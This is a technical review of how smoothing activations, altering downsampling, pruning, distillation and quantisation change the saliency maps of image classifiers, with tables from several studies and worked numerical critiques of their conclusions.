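Replacing ReLU with softplus changes the function, so the saliency map no longer describes the original model exactly. In the earlier saturation example, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$ has an output of 1 and a gradient of 0 at $x = 2$. With softplus and $\beta = 10$, the output is still almost exactly 1 and the gradient is 0.00005. With $\beta = 1$, the output falls to 0.69 and the gradient rises to 0.27. This second gradient is the slope of a function with a clearly different output, although it could be considered more informative because the original output does depend on $x$ when $x < 1$. In a deep network, the same kind of error occurs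 in every layer.

*Efficiently Training Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (2022) proposes a centred softplus that approaches ReLU as $\beta$ grows and the straight line $x/2$ as $\beta$ goes to zero. If every ReLU in a convolutional network were replaced by that straight line, the network would become a linear function, and its gradient would be the same for every image. Tampering with an image could not change its saliency map, but the map would also contain no information about the image. In the paper, $\beta$ is learned during training, with a penalty on high values, so the network keeps as much curvature as it needs for the task.

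In their 2020 paper, Dombrowski and colleagues also trained small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with softplus from the beginning, rather than swapping it in after training, so the saliency map describes the model that is actually deployed. Accuracy was comparable when $\beta$ was 5 or 10 and slightly lower when it was below 5. A network could undo a small $\beta$ by learning larger weights, since $\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(cx) = c\,\mathrm{softplus}_{c\beta}(x)$, but the overall size of the weights stayed about the same regardless of $\beta$.

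Robustness was measured by correlating the saliency maps for each test image before and after adding noise with a standard deviation of 2.5% of the input range. The table compares an ordinary ReLU network with one that combines softplus at $\beta = 10$, weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and a direct penalty on curvature.

| Method | ReLU network | Robust network |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.32 | 0.73 |
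| Gradient × input | 0.44 | 0.76 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| LRP | 0.91 | 0.98 |

These correlations compare two images within one network, not the robust network's maps with the ReLU network's. The two networks' training also differed in more than their activation functions. Results from other networks in the study, which varied only $\beta$, confirm that softplus contributes to the gain. Testing whether a softplus network uses the same parts of the image as a ReLU network would require comparing retrained copies of both.

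For β-smoothing, a simpler check is to compare the softplus copy's class scores with the base model's, which takes one extra pass. If the copy predicts another class, its map explains a prediction the base model did not make. Matching scores are weaker evidence, as the black pixel in the corner shows, but they at least rule out the worst cases.

### Smoother downsampling

*Smooth Deep Saliency* alters the layers that shrink the grid. ResNets do much of this shrinking with convolutions of stride 2, which move their filter two cells at a time, so not every cell is multiplied by every weight. Herdt and colleagues illustrate the result with a 16 × 16 image of ones and a 2 × 2 filter with the weights 1, 1, 1 and −1. Each pixel is multiplied by exactly one weight, so the gradient of the summed output is −1 at one pixel in each 2 × 2 block and 1 at the others. This creates a regular pattern of dots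 that doesn't depend on the image. In real networks, such patterns dominate gradient maps computed at hidden layers. Herdt and colleagues want to use these maps because they are finer than Grad-CAM's and less noisy than maps computed at the pixels.

They tried three remedies, and left the first downsampling layer as it was in all of them:

- The bilinear surrogate replaces each stride-2 convolution with two ordinary 3 × 3 convolutions and a step between them that shrinks the grid by averaging neighbouring cells. Training on the original data fits each replacement to the output of the layer it replaces, while the rest of the network stays frozen.
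- The backward hook keeps the network's predictions and changes only backpropagation. It shifts the gradient by one cell down, one cell across and both, and averages these three copies with the unshifted one.
- The forward hook applies the same four shifts to the layer's input on the way forwards and averages the outputs, so the predictions change as well.

Total variation measures how rough a map is by adding up the differences between neighbouring cells. Herdt and colleagues first removed each map's average and overall strength, so that a fainter map wouldn't count as smoother. For faithfulness, they used the deletion test and its counterpart, insertion, which starts from a blurred image and restores the most salient pixels first. A faithful map has a low deletion score and a high insertion score.

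| | Surrogate | Backward hook | Forward hook |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet34 accuracy (73.29% originally) | 73.12% | 73.29% | 53.25% |
| ResNet50 accuracy (76.15% originally) | 76.05% | 76.15% | 73.00% |
| Total variation, plain gradient | −12.6% | −19.5% | −21.8% |
| Total variation, DeepLIFT | −10.5% | −13.9% | −17.2% |
| Total variation, Integrated Gradients | −8.6% | −12.2% | −15.7% |
| Insertion score, DeepLIFT | +2.14% | +0.84% | −7.02% |
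| Deletion score, DeepLIFT | +11.8% | +16.2% | +44.2% |

The forward hook gives the smoothest maps but the worst scores on both tests, and it lowers the ResNet34's accuracy by twenty points. Low total variation therefore doesn't show that a map is good, since a uniformly grey map would have a total variation of zero.

The surrogate's accuracy is close to the original model's, but its class probabilities match less closely. For the ResNet34, the summed change in probability over all classes averaged 0.095, with a standard deviation of 0.123. A spread larger than the average means that the probabilities changed far more for some images than for most. Herdt and colleagues report a summed change of 0.958 for the forward hook, about half of the possible maximum of 2.

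The backward hook is the clearest case of a map that changes while the model stays the same, because the hook cannot affect the predictions. In the example with the 16 × 16 image, averaging the four shifted copies gives $(1+1+1-1)/4 = 0.5$ at every pixel, which removes the dots. The smoothed map therefore gives a positive value even to the pixels with a gradient of −1, although brightening any of them lowers the output. Herdt and colleagues call the dot pattern noise, but in this example it correctly shows how the layer uses its input.

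This fits their own explanation for the worse deletion scores. They suggest that downsampling makes some pixels count more than others in the original model, whereas the surrogate relies on pixels more evenly. If so, the surrogate's smooth map may explain the surrogate well but be slightly misleading about the base model. Their explanation also suggests that they ran the deletion test on the surrogate itself. Testing whether the surrogate's map explains the base model would require deleting pixels in the order the map ranks them and recording the base model's score.

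Comparing the two maps directly would also help. Averaging both over blocks of 2 × 2 cells removes most of the dotted pattern, and in the small example it makes the original and smoothed maps identical. If the averaged maps of a real network and its surrogate correlate at nearly 1, the rewrite has removed only the pattern. If they correlate at 0.7, either the surrogate also uses different regions or the saliency method responds to the surrogate's new layers.

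How much that matters depends on what the user wants from the map. On microscope images of tissue, the surrogate's map at an early layer highlighted individual cell nuclei, while the original model's map mostly showed dots. A pathologist who wants to know which nuclei the model uses doesn't need the differences between neighbouring grid squares, and can reasonably use the surrogate's map if the averaged maps agree. An engineer who wants to predict how the original model responds when a few pixels change needs that model's own, rougher map. Herdt and colleagues recommend starting with the backward hook, which needs no training, and training a surrogate only if the hidden-layer maps prove useful.

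## Pruning and distillation

Pruning and distillation make a network smaller, and both usually change the function it computes, so its saliency maps may rightly change too. The training that normally follows can also change the maps, because even two training runs of the same architecture produce different ones.

### Ways to shrink a network

Unstructured pruning ranks individual weights by a score, often their absolute value, and sets the lowest to zero. Every filter and feature map remains. A zero weight amounts to a missing connection, but ordinary software still stores it and multiplies by it. Strictly speaking, the architecture stays the same, since the original network could have learned those zeros.

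Structured pruning changes the architecture by removing whole channels, which makes layers narrower. Removing a channel deletes a filter, its feature map, and the next layer's weights for that map. If the removed feature map was always zero, neither the output nor the Grad-CAM map changes, because that feature map added nothing to Grad-CAM's weighted sum.

Distillation trains a new network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. The student's architecture usually differs from the teacher's, and is either a narrower version of it or one from another family.

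### High cosine similarity, worse localisation

Park, Yang and colleagues tested all three with Grad-CAM in *Attribution Preservation in Network Compression for Reliable Network Interpretation* (2020). They trained a VGG16 on Pascal VOC 2012, a set of photographs that can each show several kinds of object, and compared its maps with hand-drawn object outlines on 1,449 images. They used two measures, pointing accuracy and ROC-AUC. Pointing accuracy is the share of maps with their highest value inside the outline. ROC-AUC is the probability that a random pixel inside the outline has a higher value than a random pixel outside it, so 50% is chance.

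Unstructured pruning took 16 rounds. Each round removed 20% of the remaining weights and then trained the network for 30 epochs (passes through the training data). After the last round, $0.8^{16}$, or about 3%, of the weights remained. Structured pruning removed 70% of the channels in one step. The smallest student had one eighth of the teacher's channels in every layer.

| Network on Pascal VOC | Classification score (mean average precision) | ROC-AUC | Pointing accuracy |
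|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 91.83 | 88.79 | 80.21 |
| Unstructured pruning | 87.42 | 84.13 | 75.43 |
| Structured pruning | 83.76 | 79.98 | 75.29 |
| Student, one eighth of the channels | 76.91 | 78.74 | 67.26 |

Park and colleagues conclude that compression can ruin the maps even when the compressed network performs as well as the original. These figures don't support that conclusion, because the maps and the classification score get worse together. The team counted only correct predictions, but this meant that each network's maps were evaluated on its own set of images.

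Their ImageNet experiment is a better test. They removed 60% or 90% of a VGG16's weights in one step, fine-tuned it for 10 epochs, and used 4,276 images with outlines. The images' labels did not match the network's 1,000 classes, so they could not exclude wrong predictions and made saliency maps for each network's top-ranked class.

| VGG16 on ImageNet | Accuracy | ROC-AUC | Pointing accuracy | Cosine similarity to base maps |
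|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 73.37 | 81.64 | 91.90 | |
| 60% pruned, ordinary fine-tuning | 73.31 | 76.01 | 91.21 | 0.975 |
| 60% pruned, stochastic matching | 73.32 | 80.88 | 91.78 | 0.981 |
| 90% pruned, ordinary fine-tuning | 70.38 | 75.43 | 90.39 | 0.925 |
| 90% pruned, stochastic matching | 70.46 | 80.63 | 90.93 | 0.939 |

After 60% pruning and ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy is almost the same and the cosine similarity is close to 1, but ROC-AUC is 5.63 points lower. To see how this can happen, suppose a map has 100 cells and the object covers 20 of them. In the base map, ten object cells have the value 1, the other ten have 0.1, and the 80 background cells have 0.05. Every object cell has a higher value than every background cell, so the ROC-AUC is 100%. If the ten weak object cells drop to 0 in the altered map, they are lower than every background cell and the ROC-AUC falls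 to 50%.

The cosine similarity of the two maps is still 0.995. It depends on products of cell values, so it mostly reflects the ten bright cells, which contribute 10 of the 10.3 in the base map's sum of squares. ROC-AUC depends only on how the cells rank, so weak object cells count as much as bright ones. Pointing accuracy is unchanged because the highest value stays inside the object. On ImageNet, where pointing accuracy fell by only 0.69 points, the peak probably also stayed mostly on the object, while weaker parts of the object no longer scored higher than the background.

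The loss in ROC-AUC must be spread over many images. An average cosine similarity can also hide a few badly damaged maps, but these can't be the main cause of the loss. If 5% of the images had a similarity of 0.5 and the rest had 1, the average would be 0.975. Those 5% would then each have to lose 113 points of ROC-AUC to lower the average by 5.63, which is more than the 100-point scale allows.

Much of the drop in ROC-AUC from the base model to the 60% pruned network may come from fine-tuning rather than from the removed weights. Both pruned networks had 10 epochs of fine-tuning that the base model did not. Going from 60% to 90% pruning lowers cosine similarity from 0.975 to 0.925, which triples its distance from 1, but lowers ROC-AUC by only another 0.58 points. Fine-tuning the unpruned VGG16 for the same 10 epochs would test this explanation.

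*Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) used such a control for DeiT-III, a vision transformer. Fine-tuning without pruning lowered its accuracy from 83.7% to 81.6% and raised its average confidence from 0.78 to 0.89. In 10 of 14 comparisons on measures of neurons, learned features and saliency maps, fine-tuning alone had at least as large an effect as removing 70% of the weights. Zhang measured the maps' faithfulness, not their similarity to the dense (unpruned) model's maps, so the results don't show how much of the VGG16's loss came from fine-tuning. The results do show that, without this control, the effects of training can be mistaken for effects of pruning.

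### Training a network to keep its maps

Park and colleagues' remedy adds a penalty to the training loss whenever the altered model's map $M_s$ differs from the base model's map $M_t$:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \beta \sum_{j}\left\lVert \frac{M_s^{(j)}}{\lVert M_s^{(j)}\rVert} - \frac{M_t^{(j)}}{\lVert M_t^{(j)}\rVert}\right\rVert$$

Here $L_{\text{task}}$ is the ordinary training loss, $j$ runs over the chosen layers and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The experiments use only the last convolutional layer. The team tried three kinds of map:

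- Equal weighting squares every feature map and adds them up. Earlier work had used this to make students more accurate. The result is the same for every class.
- Sensitivity weighting uses the Grad-CAM map for the class that the base model ranks first.
- Stochastic matching drops random feature maps from the weighted sum during training, so that the altered model can't just imitate one fixed picture.

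On the VGG16 with 60% pruning, the three versions raised ROC-AUC from 76.01 to 76.52, 79.82 and 80.88 respectively. Most of the gain therefore depends on class-specific gradients. The best version recovered 4.87 of the 5.63 lost points. Cosine similarity rose by only 0.006.

Dividing each map by its length also ties the penalty to cosine similarity, because the squared distance between two maps of length 1 equals $2 - 2\cos$. A matched network's high cosine similarity is therefore nearly a measure of how well it met its own training target. Park and colleagues report this distance as a second measure, meant to capture differences in intensity, but the division has already removed intensity.

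Their structured pruning test on ImageNet used a ResNet34 with 10% of its channels removed. Sensitivity weighting raised ROC-AUC from 81.20 to 84.70 and pointing accuracy from 83.96 to 88.33. The results don't include the unpruned ResNet34, so the weighting may have only recovered quality lost in pruning, or it may have improved on the original maps.

### Medical images with up to 95% of the weights removed

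Khalid, Saleem and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability*, pruned ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 networks for chest X-rays and photographs of skin lesions. They went up to 95% in steps of 5 points, with three random seeds, and compared four ways of choosing weights:

- Magnitude pruning removes the weights with the smallest absolute values.
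- SNIP multiplies each weight by the gradient of the loss with respect to it, and removes the weights with the smallest absolute products.
- GraSP uses second derivatives to keep the weights that help gradients flow through the network.
- Random pruning ignores the weights' values.

SNIP would keep a weight of 0.01 with a gradient of 50 and remove a weight of 1 with a gradient of 0.1, while magnitude pruning would do the opposite.

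Khalid and colleagues compared the Grad-CAM maps of dense and pruned networks by the IoU of their top 20% of pixels. With magnitude pruning, the maps were nearly identical at low sparsity (the share of weights removed) but changed abruptly at high sparsity. With SNIP, similarity fell gradually and stayed higher than with the other methods at extreme sparsity. With GraSP, the maps already differed from the dense network's at low sparsity but changed little as sparsity increased. With random pruning, the similarity quickly disappeared.

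This ranking doesn't isolate the effect of which weights each method removes, because the team also pruned at different stages of training. They applied SNIP and GraSP to a network pretrained on ImageNet and then trained it on the medical images. They applied magnitude and random pruning to the finished medical network and did not retrain it, a difference they acknowledge. At low sparsity, a magnitude-pruned network is almost identical to the dense one, so their maps should match. A SNIP or GraSP network comes from a separate training run, so its maps could differ for that reason alone. At 95% sparsity, only the SNIP and GraSP networks could recover from the damage, because only they were trained after pruning. The IoU between the maps of the three dense networks, one per seed, could serve as a baseline for how much maps vary between training runs.

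In a deletion test of faithfulness, the relative fall in predicted probability stayed fairly stable across all sparsity levels for networks pruned with SNIP or GraSP, even as their maps became less similar to the dense model's. These maps may therefore still have marked regions that mattered to the pruned networks. With random pruning, the fall quickly approached zero as sparsity increased.

To explain the failures at 95%, Khalid and colleagues counted gradients below 0.0001 and activations below 0.01 in the layer that Grad-CAM reads. These are the figures for the ResNet-50 on chest X-rays:

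| Network | Near-zero gradients | Near-zero activations |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 29.2% | 58.4% |
| SNIP | 30.0% | 48.7% |
| GraSP | 76.3% | 55.7% |
| Magnitude | 100.0% | 3.4% |
| Random | 96.5% | 32.1% |

They suggest that magnitude pruning ruins the maps because the gradients collapse while the activations remain. Small gradients alone can't explain this, because multiplying every gradient by 0.0001 would make the Grad-CAM map fainter but leave the top 20% of pixels where they were. The gradients must also have changed relative to one another, or the feature maps themselves must have changed. The activation column offers some evidence that the feature maps changed. In the dense ResNet-50, more than half of the activations are near zero, but after magnitude pruning almost none are. Feature maps that respond nearly everywhere could produce the diffuse saliency maps the team saw. The DenseNet-121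 does not show the same shift, so this can't be the whole explanation.

Classification performance dropped earlier for rare diseases than for common ones, but map similarity was not consistently related to how common a disease was. The second finding is weak because a sample of 500 that keeps the test set's proportions contains only one or two X-rays from the rarest class, which has 55 of the 21,081 chest X-rays in the test set.

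*Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) reports that as more attention layers are removed from a language model, its most important features overlap less with those of the unpruned model.

### Clearer maps and similar maps

Some studies report that moderate pruning improves saliency maps, but they don't measure how similar the maps are to the dense model's. Suwal, Clifford and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?*, pruned a ResNet-18 trained on ten ImageNet classes. They used the Gini index to measure how concentrated each map was. The index is 0 when all pixels have the same importance and close to 1 when a single pixel has all of it. Moving a map's bright region to the opposite corner leaves the index unchanged, so a pruned network could score well even if its maps highlight different places from the dense model's.

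Concentration peaked at about 10% pruning for plain gradients and 20% for Integrated Gradients. The maps looked more sharply focused on the object at 10% to 30% pruning and had more visible background noise from 50% onwards. Faithfulness followed a different pattern. In a deletion test with Integrated Gradients, accuracy fell most steeply at 50% to 70% pruning, where the maps looked noisier.

After each round of pruning, they also reset the remaining weights to their starting values and retrained the network. The networks' accuracy varied between 83.08% and 85.58% without a clear trend, so ordinary variation between training runs may explain some of the differences between their saliency maps.

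In *Smaller is Better*, a study of traffic signs, Suwal, Garg and colleagues (2025) removed 10% to 20% of the network and judged the resulting saliency maps clearer. But the Gini index, which is higher for more concentrated maps, changed by at most 0.01 for VGG-16 networks pruned after training and fell by 0.04 to 0.25 for networks pruned before training on the American signs. The team argues that pruning directs the maps to more relevant features without concentrating them. The maps might also look clearer because of how software scales them for display.

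Both studies treat a steeper fall in accuracy as evidence of more faithful maps, but Zhang's results suggest another explanation. Pruned vision transformers lost confidence faster than the dense model whether Zhang deleted the most salient pixels first or deleted pixels in random order. The saliency map's advantage over random order shrank from 0.18 for the dense model to 0.14 at 70% pruning and 0.01 at 90%. The pruned networks had become more fragile, and their maps were no better. Deleting pixels in random order would show whether the same is true of the ResNet-18 and the traffic sign networks.

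Pruning can also damage maps without visibly changing predictions. In *Smaller is Better*, Suwal and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Tan, in which removing the least important neurons without fine-tuning left the predictions the same but caused the explanations to collapse.

### What ordinary distillation passes on

A student trained only on its teacher's outputs receives no direct information about which pixels the teacher used. Alharbi, Vu and Thai (2021) found in *Learning Interpretation with Explainable Knowledge Distillation* that such students' explanations could be inconsistent with the teacher's. On Pascal VOC, Park and colleagues measured a cosine similarity between student and teacher saliency maps of 0.705 for a student with half the channels, 0.650 with a quarter and 0.563 with an eighth.

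Those figures combine the effects of distillation and a smaller architecture. Wilfling, Valdenegro-Toro and Zullich (2024) separated the two in *Evaluating the Quality of Saliency Maps for Distilled Convolutional Neural Networks*. Their teacher was a ResNet-50, and their student was a MobileNetV3-small with a tenth of the parameters. They trained five students at each of five settings, which ranged from learning only from the true labels to learning only from the teacher's outputs. They then tested Grad-CAM and three variants on 615 images with object outlines.

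The students trained only on the teacher's outputs were the most accurate, at 84.43% compared with the teacher's 81.45%. But among the students, those trained without distillation consistently had the saliency maps that scored best for faithfulness and for overlap with the outlines. The architecture was the same in every case, so the difference comes from the training targets.

The result may depend on the unusual temperature that Wilfling and colleagues used. Distillation divides the class scores by the temperature before applying softmax, and they set it to 50. With 50 classes, a class that scores 10 points above all the others then gets a probability of 2.4%, while each of the others gets 2.0%. These targets are almost uniform, and a lower temperature might give different maps. Wilfling and colleagues also measured the quality of the maps rather than their similarity to the teacher's,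 so a student could score well with quite different maps.

### When the student copies the maps

Matching losses train the student's maps to resemble the teacher's, and the resemblance may hide a real difference in what the two networks use. This is possible with Grad-CAM because each cell in the last convolutional layer of a VGG16 receives input from a square of 196 × 196 pixels, most of a 224 × 224 image. A cell on a bird can therefore carry information about the water around the bird. A student could learn to produce high values on the bird while still using the water to choose the label.

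Park and colleagues offer two pieces of evidence that the student does more than imitate its teacher's maps. The first is that matching Grad-CAM maps also improved maps from methods that were not part of the loss. For the student with one eighth of the channels, matching recovered 93% of the lost ROC-AUC with Grad-CAM, 77% with excitation backpropagation, 73% with relative attributing propagation and 50% with LRP. The last three methods all pass relevance back through the layers. The student evidently changed in more than its Grad-CAM maps, but the recovery was largest for the method used in training. The student's classification score also rose from 76.91 to 80.86, so some of the improvement in its maps may come from better classification.

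The second is a test that deletes the most salient pixels from all the training images and trains a separate classifier on what remains. The matched student's maps did almost as well as the teacher's. But this test shows only that the marked pixels help a new classifier recognise the object, so a student that copied the teacher's maps would pass even if it ignored those pixels when classifying.

Changing the evidence in the image is a more direct test. Parchami-Araghi, Böhle and colleagues (2024) did this in *Good Teachers Explain*, using pictures of land birds and water birds. In the training images, the background always matched the type of bird, so a student could reproduce the labels from the background alone, but the teacher had learned to use the bird. At test time, the researchers swapped the backgrounds. To match the student's maps to the teacher's, they used a loss based on cosine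 similarity, $1 - \cos(E_t, E_s)$, where $E_t$ and $E_s$ are the teacher's and student's maps for the class that the teacher predicts. *XD-RCDepth* (2025) uses a similar loss for networks that estimate distance.

| Student | Accuracy, ordinary → matched | Agreement with teacher, ordinary → matched |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 20.5% → 32.2% | 55.5% → 64.4% |
| EfficientNet | 27.5% → 37.8% | 59.0% → 68.7% |
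| MobileNet | 22.3% → 36.0% | 57.0% → 68.2% |
| ShuffleNet | 23.1% → 37.0% | 57.1% → 68.6% |

Matching made every student agree more with the teacher, so it changed what the students based their answers on and not just how their maps looked. But the matched students were still right on less than half of the images, and with only two classes, this means they gave the answer suggested by the background on most of them. The ordinary ConvNeXt student agreed with the teacher on 55.5% of the images but was right on only 20.5%, so the teacher must also have been wrong on at least 35%. Even so, a matching loss that pointed to the bird throughout training did not stop the students from relying on the background.

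The objection is weaker for B-cos networks, which Parchami-Araghi and colleagues also tested. In these networks, the explanation consists of the weights that the network effectively applies to the image, so copying the explanation constrains the calculation. A B-cos vision transformer normally gives similar explanations only when the image moves by multiples of 16 pixels, the width of its patches. When a student transformer was trained to match a convolutional teacher's explanations, its explanations followed the teacher's 4-pixel pattern instead.

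For ordinary networks, a high similarity score after matching is weak evidence that the student uses the same parts of the image as the teacher. In Park and colleagues' ImageNet test, matching raised ROC-AUC by 4.87 points but accuracy by only 0.01. Covering the regions where the matched network's map differs from that of the ordinarily fine-tuned network would help show whether the two networks use different parts of the image.

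## Quantisation: the same layers at lower precision

Quantisation rounds a network's weights, and sometimes its activations, to the nearest of a small set of values. The layers and their connections stay the same, but the rounding slightly changes the function the network computes.

### Rounding to 8 and 4 bits

Networks usually come out of training with 32-bit weights. Post-training quantisation rounds these finished weights. Quantisation-aware training simulates the rounding during training, so that the network can adapt to it. A simple post-training scheme for $b$ bits divides each weight by a step size $s$, rounds to a whole number and multiplies by $s$ again:

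$$Q(w) = s\cdot\mathrm{round}\!\left(\frac{w}{s}\right), \qquad s = \frac{\max|w|}{2^{b-1}-1}$$

The whole numbers run from −127 to 127 with 8 bits and from −7 to 7 with 4 bits. For a unit with the four weights below, the step is 0.01 at 8 bits and 0.181 at 4 bits.

| | $w_1$ | $w_2$ | $w_3$ | $w_4$ | Output if all inputs are 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 bits | 1.27 | −0.504 | 0.083 | 0.036 | 0.885 |
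| 8 bits | 1.27 | −0.50 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.890 |
| 4 bits, nearest value | 1.27 | −0.544 | 0 | 0 | 0.726 |
| 4 bits, with error correction | 1.27 | −0.544 | 0.181 | 0 | 0.907 |

At 4 bits, rounding to the nearest value turns the two smallest weights into zeros, as magnitude pruning would. The last row follows the idea behind greedy path following quantization (GPFQ), which is designed to preserve each layer's output. It rounds the weights in order, first adjusting each one to offset the error so far. After the second weight, the output is 0.040 too low, so the third weight is raised from 0.083 to 0.123, which rounds up to 0.181.

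Error correction reduces the error in the output from 0.159 to 0.022, but it more than doubles the third weight. The plain gradient of this unit is its list of weights, so the third input's importance in the saliency map also more than doubles. GPFQ has to match the output for many calibration images at once, so it has less freedom to reduce the output error by distorting individual weights.

Rounding the activations also causes a problem for gradient methods. Rounding is a step function, so its slope is zero almost everywhere, and these methods need a workaround that treats it as a straight line. Rabbi and colleagues avoided this problem by using GPFQ to quantise only the weights.

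### DenseNet161 and EfficientNet-B0

Rabbi and colleagues fine-tuned five pretrained networks to tell pizza from steak, with a set of 1,250 images, and "bike" from "bicycle", with 1,000 images of vehicles in Bangladesh. They then compared the Grad-CAM and LIME maps of each network before and after quantisation. These are the average Pearson correlations with the full-precision maps:

| Network | Grad-CAM, 8 bits | Grad-CAM, 4 bits | LIME, 8 bits | LIME, 4 bits |
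|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet161 | 0.977 | 0.975 | 0.987 | 0.984 |
| VGG19 | 0.982 | 0.958 | 0.963 | 0.831 |
| ResNet18 | 0.878 | 0.715 | 0.825 | 0.556 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.811 | 0.748 | 0.384 | 0.284 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.670 | 0.593 | 0.228 | 0.109 |

The other two metrics show the same contrast. At 8 bits, DenseNet161's LIME maps have an SSIM of 0.979 and a top-20% IoU of 0.799, while EfficientNet-B0's have an SSIM of 0.195 and an IoU close to chance. EfficientNet-B0's higher Grad-CAM correlation may be partly due to the coarse grid. Rabbi and colleagues don't report a comparison between maps of different images, so it is unclear how far 0.670 is above that baseline.

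Something other than rounding may also have changed the maps. The step size is about 18 times larger at 4 bits than at 8, but DenseNet161's similarity to the full-precision model is almost the same at both. Its two quantised versions are more similar to each other (0.995 with Grad-CAM, 0.994 with LIME) than either is to the original. If rounding were the only cause, the 8-bit version should be much closer to the original than to the 4-bit one. Running the conversion with rounding switched off would show whether another step, shared by both conversions, affected the maps.

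### When the label changes

Rabbi and colleagues looked separately at images that the full-precision network classified correctly and the quantised one did not. The average Grad-CAM correlation on these images was negative for every network. At 8 bits it ranged from −0.626 to −0.051 on the food images and from −0.358 to −0.108 on the vehicles. The 4-bit results were similar. They conclude that when a quantised network changes its answer, it usually relies on different parts of the image.

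Negative averages are odd, though, because unrelated maps should correlate at about zero or somewhat above it. With only two classes, a negative correlation can arise without any change in evidence, because whatever counts for pizza usually counts against steak. Suppose that, in a single network, Grad-CAM's weighted sum for pizza in four cells is (3, 1, −1, −3), and the sum for steak is the exact opposite. After the final ReLU, the two maps are (3, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 3), which correlate at −0.67.

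This would explain the result if each map showed the class that its own network predicted. Rabbi and colleagues specify only a "target class", so we can't tell whether that was the case. Mapping the same class in both networks would show whether this explanation is right. They also don't report how many images changed label. They describe the loss of accuracy as marginal, so some of these averages may come from very few images.

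### Different maps, similar deletion scores

The most puzzling result comes from the tests of faithfulness. Rabbi and colleagues deleted blocks of 16 × 16 pixels in the order given by the map, replacing them with black, and recorded the network's confidence in the class that the full-precision model had predicted. For insertion, they restored the blocks on a blurred copy. The gap between the insertion and deletion scores should be large if the map ranks the important blocks first. These are the results for LIME:

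| Network | Correlation with original map, 4 bits | Gap, full precision | Gap, 8 bits | Gap, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet161 | 0.984 | 0.110 | 0.097 | 0.092 |
| VGG19 | 0.831 | 0.425 | 0.406 | 0.336 |
| ResNet18 | 0.556 | 0.127 | 0.086 | 0.086 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.284 | 0.056 | 0.153 | 0.125 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.109 | 0.156 | 0.179 | 0.141 |

EfficientNet-B0's 4-bit maps have almost nothing in common with the originals, but its gap shrank by only 0.015. VGG19's maps stayed much more similar to the originals, yet its gap shrank by 0.089. Rabbi and colleagues infer from the mostly stable scores that quantisation does not noticeably change the features behind the original predictions. This is hard to reconcile with their main conclusion, that quantisation can substantially alter how a model reaches its decisions. At least four explanations fit the numbers.

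Rounding can move a saliency map from one region to another when either region is enough to identify the object. Suppose a network's score for "bicycle" is the larger of two values, 1.00 for the front wheel and 0.99 for the rear wheel. The gradient falls entirely on the front wheel. If rounding raises the rear wheel's value to 1.01, the score changes by only 1%, but the gradient moves entirely to the rear wheel. Deleting either wheel alone hardly lowers the score in either network, so the two maps do about equally well in a deletion test. Pizza images have many such regions, since almost any slice is enough to identify the pizza.

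**LIME may be noisy.** Two LIME runs on the same EfficientNet-B0 might also correlate at only 0.2, and their maps would have similar deletion scores because they would be equally poor estimates. Rabbi and colleagues report no repeat run of the full-precision networks, so the LIME correlations have no baseline. DenseNet161's correlation of 0.987 shows either that sampling noise was small for that network or that both runs used the same random patches. The noise could still be large for EfficientNet-B0, because it depends on how well LIME's linear model fits the particular network.

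**The deletion test may not distinguish good maps from bad ones.** A two-class network has to divide its confidence between two labels even when the image is entirely black. If it calls a black image a bicycle with 90% confidence, deleting pixels from a picture of a bicycle in any order barely lowers the score. Rabbi and colleagues don't give scores for a random order, which would show how much the maps contribute. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) includes this comparison. On a small vision transformer, Grad-CAM maps had a deletion score of 0.492, slightly worse than the 0.480 for random maps (lower is better). Without the random maps, 0.492 might pass for a moderate result. Attention rollout, which combines the attention weights of all layers, scored 0.221 on the same model.

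The quantised network may depend on different parts of the image from the full-precision network. Each map could then be faithful to its own network, even though the maps differ.

Three further measurements would help to tell these explanations apart:

| Explanation | Two LIME runs on the full-precision network | Original map's order, used to delete blocks in the quantised network | Random order in the quantised network |
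|---|---|---|---|
| Several sufficient regions | Similar maps | About as good as the new map | Clearly worse |
| Noisy LIME | Maps as different as before and after quantisation | About as good as the new map | Worse, unless the maps are nearly all noise |
| Blunt test | Either | About as good as the new map | About as good as the new map |
| Changed evidence | Similar maps | Clearly worse | Clearly worse |

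More than one explanation may hold, and the explanations could differ between networks. A researcher could test directly for sufficient regions by covering the area that only the original map marks, then the area that only the new map marks, then both. If confidence dropped sharply only when both were covered, either area would be enough on its own.

### Earlier results on ImageNet

*Evaluating the Use of Interpretable Quantized Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource-Constrained Deployment* (Rogers, De La Iglesia and Zebin, 2023), an earlier study, also found that maps changed while accuracy held. It compared 8-bit and full-precision versions of four small networks on 50,000 ImageNet images. The saliency method was EigenCAM, which finds the dominant pattern in the last layer's activations without using gradients or a target class.

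MobileNetV2's accuracy fell by only 0.22 points, from 71.88% to 71.66%, but its maps differed by a root mean squared error of 79.5 grey levels out of 255. ResNet18 lost 0.26 points and its maps differed by 29.2. ShuffleNetV2's maps differed by 90.7 without quantisation-aware training, so a large difference doesn't require it. Such training might still account for the gap between MobileNetV2, which had it, and ResNet18, which was quantised after training.

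Part of the error may come from EigenCAM itself. The dominant pattern has no natural sign, so a tiny change in the activations can make the software return it with light and dark reversed. If grey levels are evenly spread, two unrelated maps differ by about 104, while a map and its own negative differ by about 147. In the 5% of images with the largest differences, three of the four networks averaged between 144 and 149. This is only suggestive, because grey levels in real maps aren't evenly spread. Comparing each map with both its counterpart and the counterpart's negative, and keeping the smaller error, would show how many had flipped.

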